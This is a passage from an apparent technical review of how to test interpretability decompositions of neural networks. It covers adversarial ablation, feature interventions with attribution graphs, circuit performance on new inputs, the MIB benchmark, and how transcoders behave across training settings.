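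Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition wouldn't pass an unlimited search either. Networks seem to store more circuits than they have neurons, and each unused circuit adds a little interference. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add 0.001 or −0.001 to some value at random. Most of this cancels, typically leaving a total of about 0.1 or −0.1. A search could remove every circuit with a negative contribution, and the roughly 5,000 left would add up to about 5. This might change the output completely, even though each circuit could reasonably be called unimportant for that input.

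The researchers make this kind of fine-tuning harder by using the same $r_c$ for all 128 evaluation passages. A mask that relies on accidental interference in one passage is unlikely to do much harm on the others, whereas a systematic fault in the decomposition should affect many of them, so the result after 320 steps is harder to dismiss. But the search still adjusts tens of thousands of masks and may have found a combination that suits this particular batch. Testing the worst mask on new passages would help settle this.

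They don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which ablations people will want to perform. Someone who wants to erase a network's knowledge of biology, for example, might remove the pieces that are important only in biology texts, and the network should then behave as before on everything else. Robustness to a mask that no one would use matters less. Even so, they think their decomposition should be much more robust than it is.

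Adversarial ablation doesn't test whether each piece is simple. If one piece combines two circuits, the importance network can mark it important whenever the original network's output depends on either circuit, and the search then can't remove it. The method also doesn't carry over directly to SAEs and transcoders. Their inactive features contribute zero whether or not they are masked, so no choice of mask over those features would change the output.

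### Changing a feature and following the effects

A decomposition also predicts the effect of changing one of its parts. Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions for a cross-layer transcoder they trained on an 18-layer model. For each of 20 prompts, they used an attribution graph to calculate how much every active feature influenced later features, both directly and through other features. They then removed each feature's contribution in the original model and measured how much the later features changed.

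The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. This measure compares rankings, and is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The graph therefore predicted fairly well which effects would be large and which would be small. In the plotted examples, few pairs of features had a strong predicted influence and almost no effect, or the reverse.

This doesn't show that the graph predicted whether a feature would strengthen or weaken another, because the researchers compared only the sizes of the effects. Some agreement is also almost guaranteed, because when attention patterns are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another depends on known weights between them. If feature A excites B, and B excites C, then weakening A will weaken B almost by definition. The effect on C is more informative because it depends on how the original MLPs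 respond.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the original model and in a replacement model with the error terms added back. The two models match exactly before the change, so any later difference comes from how they respond to it. One layer after the change, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, which is what two effects of equal size would give at that similarity.

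The agreement worsened with depth, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the errors in size arise because the replacement model holds the normalisation steps fixed. An explanation can therefore be accurate from one layer to the next and still give poor predictions across the whole network.

This kind of test could expose the shortcut in the XOR example, where deleting an intermediate result affects the network and the cross-layer transcoder differently. If cross-layer transcoders skipped many such steps in real models, we might expect them to do worse than per-layer transcoders, but the two had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had a smaller error one layer after the change, though in the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. These results don't rule out skipped steps, but they give little sign that the problem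 is much worse in cross-layer transcoders.

Experiments that support an explanation of how a model handles a particular prompt are often less demanding. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features at once and checked only whether other features and the output moved in the predicted direction. They also tried intervening at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. To change the model's answer, they often had to push features well below zero instead of switching them off. In a study of how the model completes an acronym, reversing one feature at its normal strength had little effect on the answer, but reversing it at five times that strength did affect it. These results show that a feature can influence an answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much it normally does.

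### New inputs

Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a fundamentally different function from the network's, and so could make large errors on other inputs. A simple test is to splice the decomposition into the network and run the original and spliced networks on unusual inputs, such as a rare language or misspelled text. The researcher should compare the two networks' predictions with each other as well as with the correct answers, because the original network may also do badly on these inputs.

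A decomposition may fail because it contains a wrong mechanism or because it lacks features for the new material. In 2025, SAEs for an image model worked on captions but failed on multiple-choice questions, probably because they lacked features for the questions.

New inputs are most informative when an explanation implies a definite result for them. Wang and colleagues' explanation of the name task has three steps: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. If a sentence repeats both names, these steps leave no name to output. If GPT-2 small still gives the right answer, the three steps can't be the whole explanation, even if the circuit works perfectly on the original sentences.

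*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits for the name task on variants of the sentences used to derive them. On the usual scale, a score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole network. A circuit derived from sentences about two people scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with added filler and −0.62 on sentences about three people. Another circuit scored −0.12 on sentences with the names in the order used to derive it, but 0.20 with the first two names swapped. The scores depend on the choice of test sentences, but since both circuits did badly even on their original sentences, the results are weak evidence about whether a good circuit would work on new ones.

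A circuit can also match the full model well on average but poorly on some ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for the inputs on which a circuit's predictions differ most from the full model's. The circuits for the name task and for a code documentation task both failed to match the model on some ordinary examples of those tasks. Researchers should therefore examine the worst cases in familiar data before drawing conclusions from unfamiliar data.

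Results like these are hard to compare when every research group chooses its own inputs and scores. The MIB benchmark provides a standard set of models, tasks and altered inputs for interventions. One part measures how well a method finds the components that matter most for a task, and the other measures how well a method finds where a network's activations represent a particular variable, such as which name a sentence repeats. A private test set prevents developers from tuning their methods to the answers. MIB measures success only on chosen tasks, so a high score doesn't show that a decomposition accounts for everything else the network does.

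Researchers can also keep the text the same and change what each reconstruction receives as input. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two groups of transcoders to reproduce their small transformer's final predictions, one in the clean-input setting and the other in the error-propagating setting. They then tested each group in both settings.

| Training | Loss increase in the same setting (best result) | Loss increase in the other setting |
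|---|---|---|
| Signals from the intact network | 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Signals altered by earlier transcoders | 0.32 | About 1.6 to 2.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on altered signals had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors. Their own parameter decomposition was more stable across settings, though not always the best. Some of this stability may come from its training, which included many combinations of intact and weakened parts. The transcoders' results still show that a decomposition can closely match a network's predictions in one setting and fail on the same text when its inputs come from a different source.
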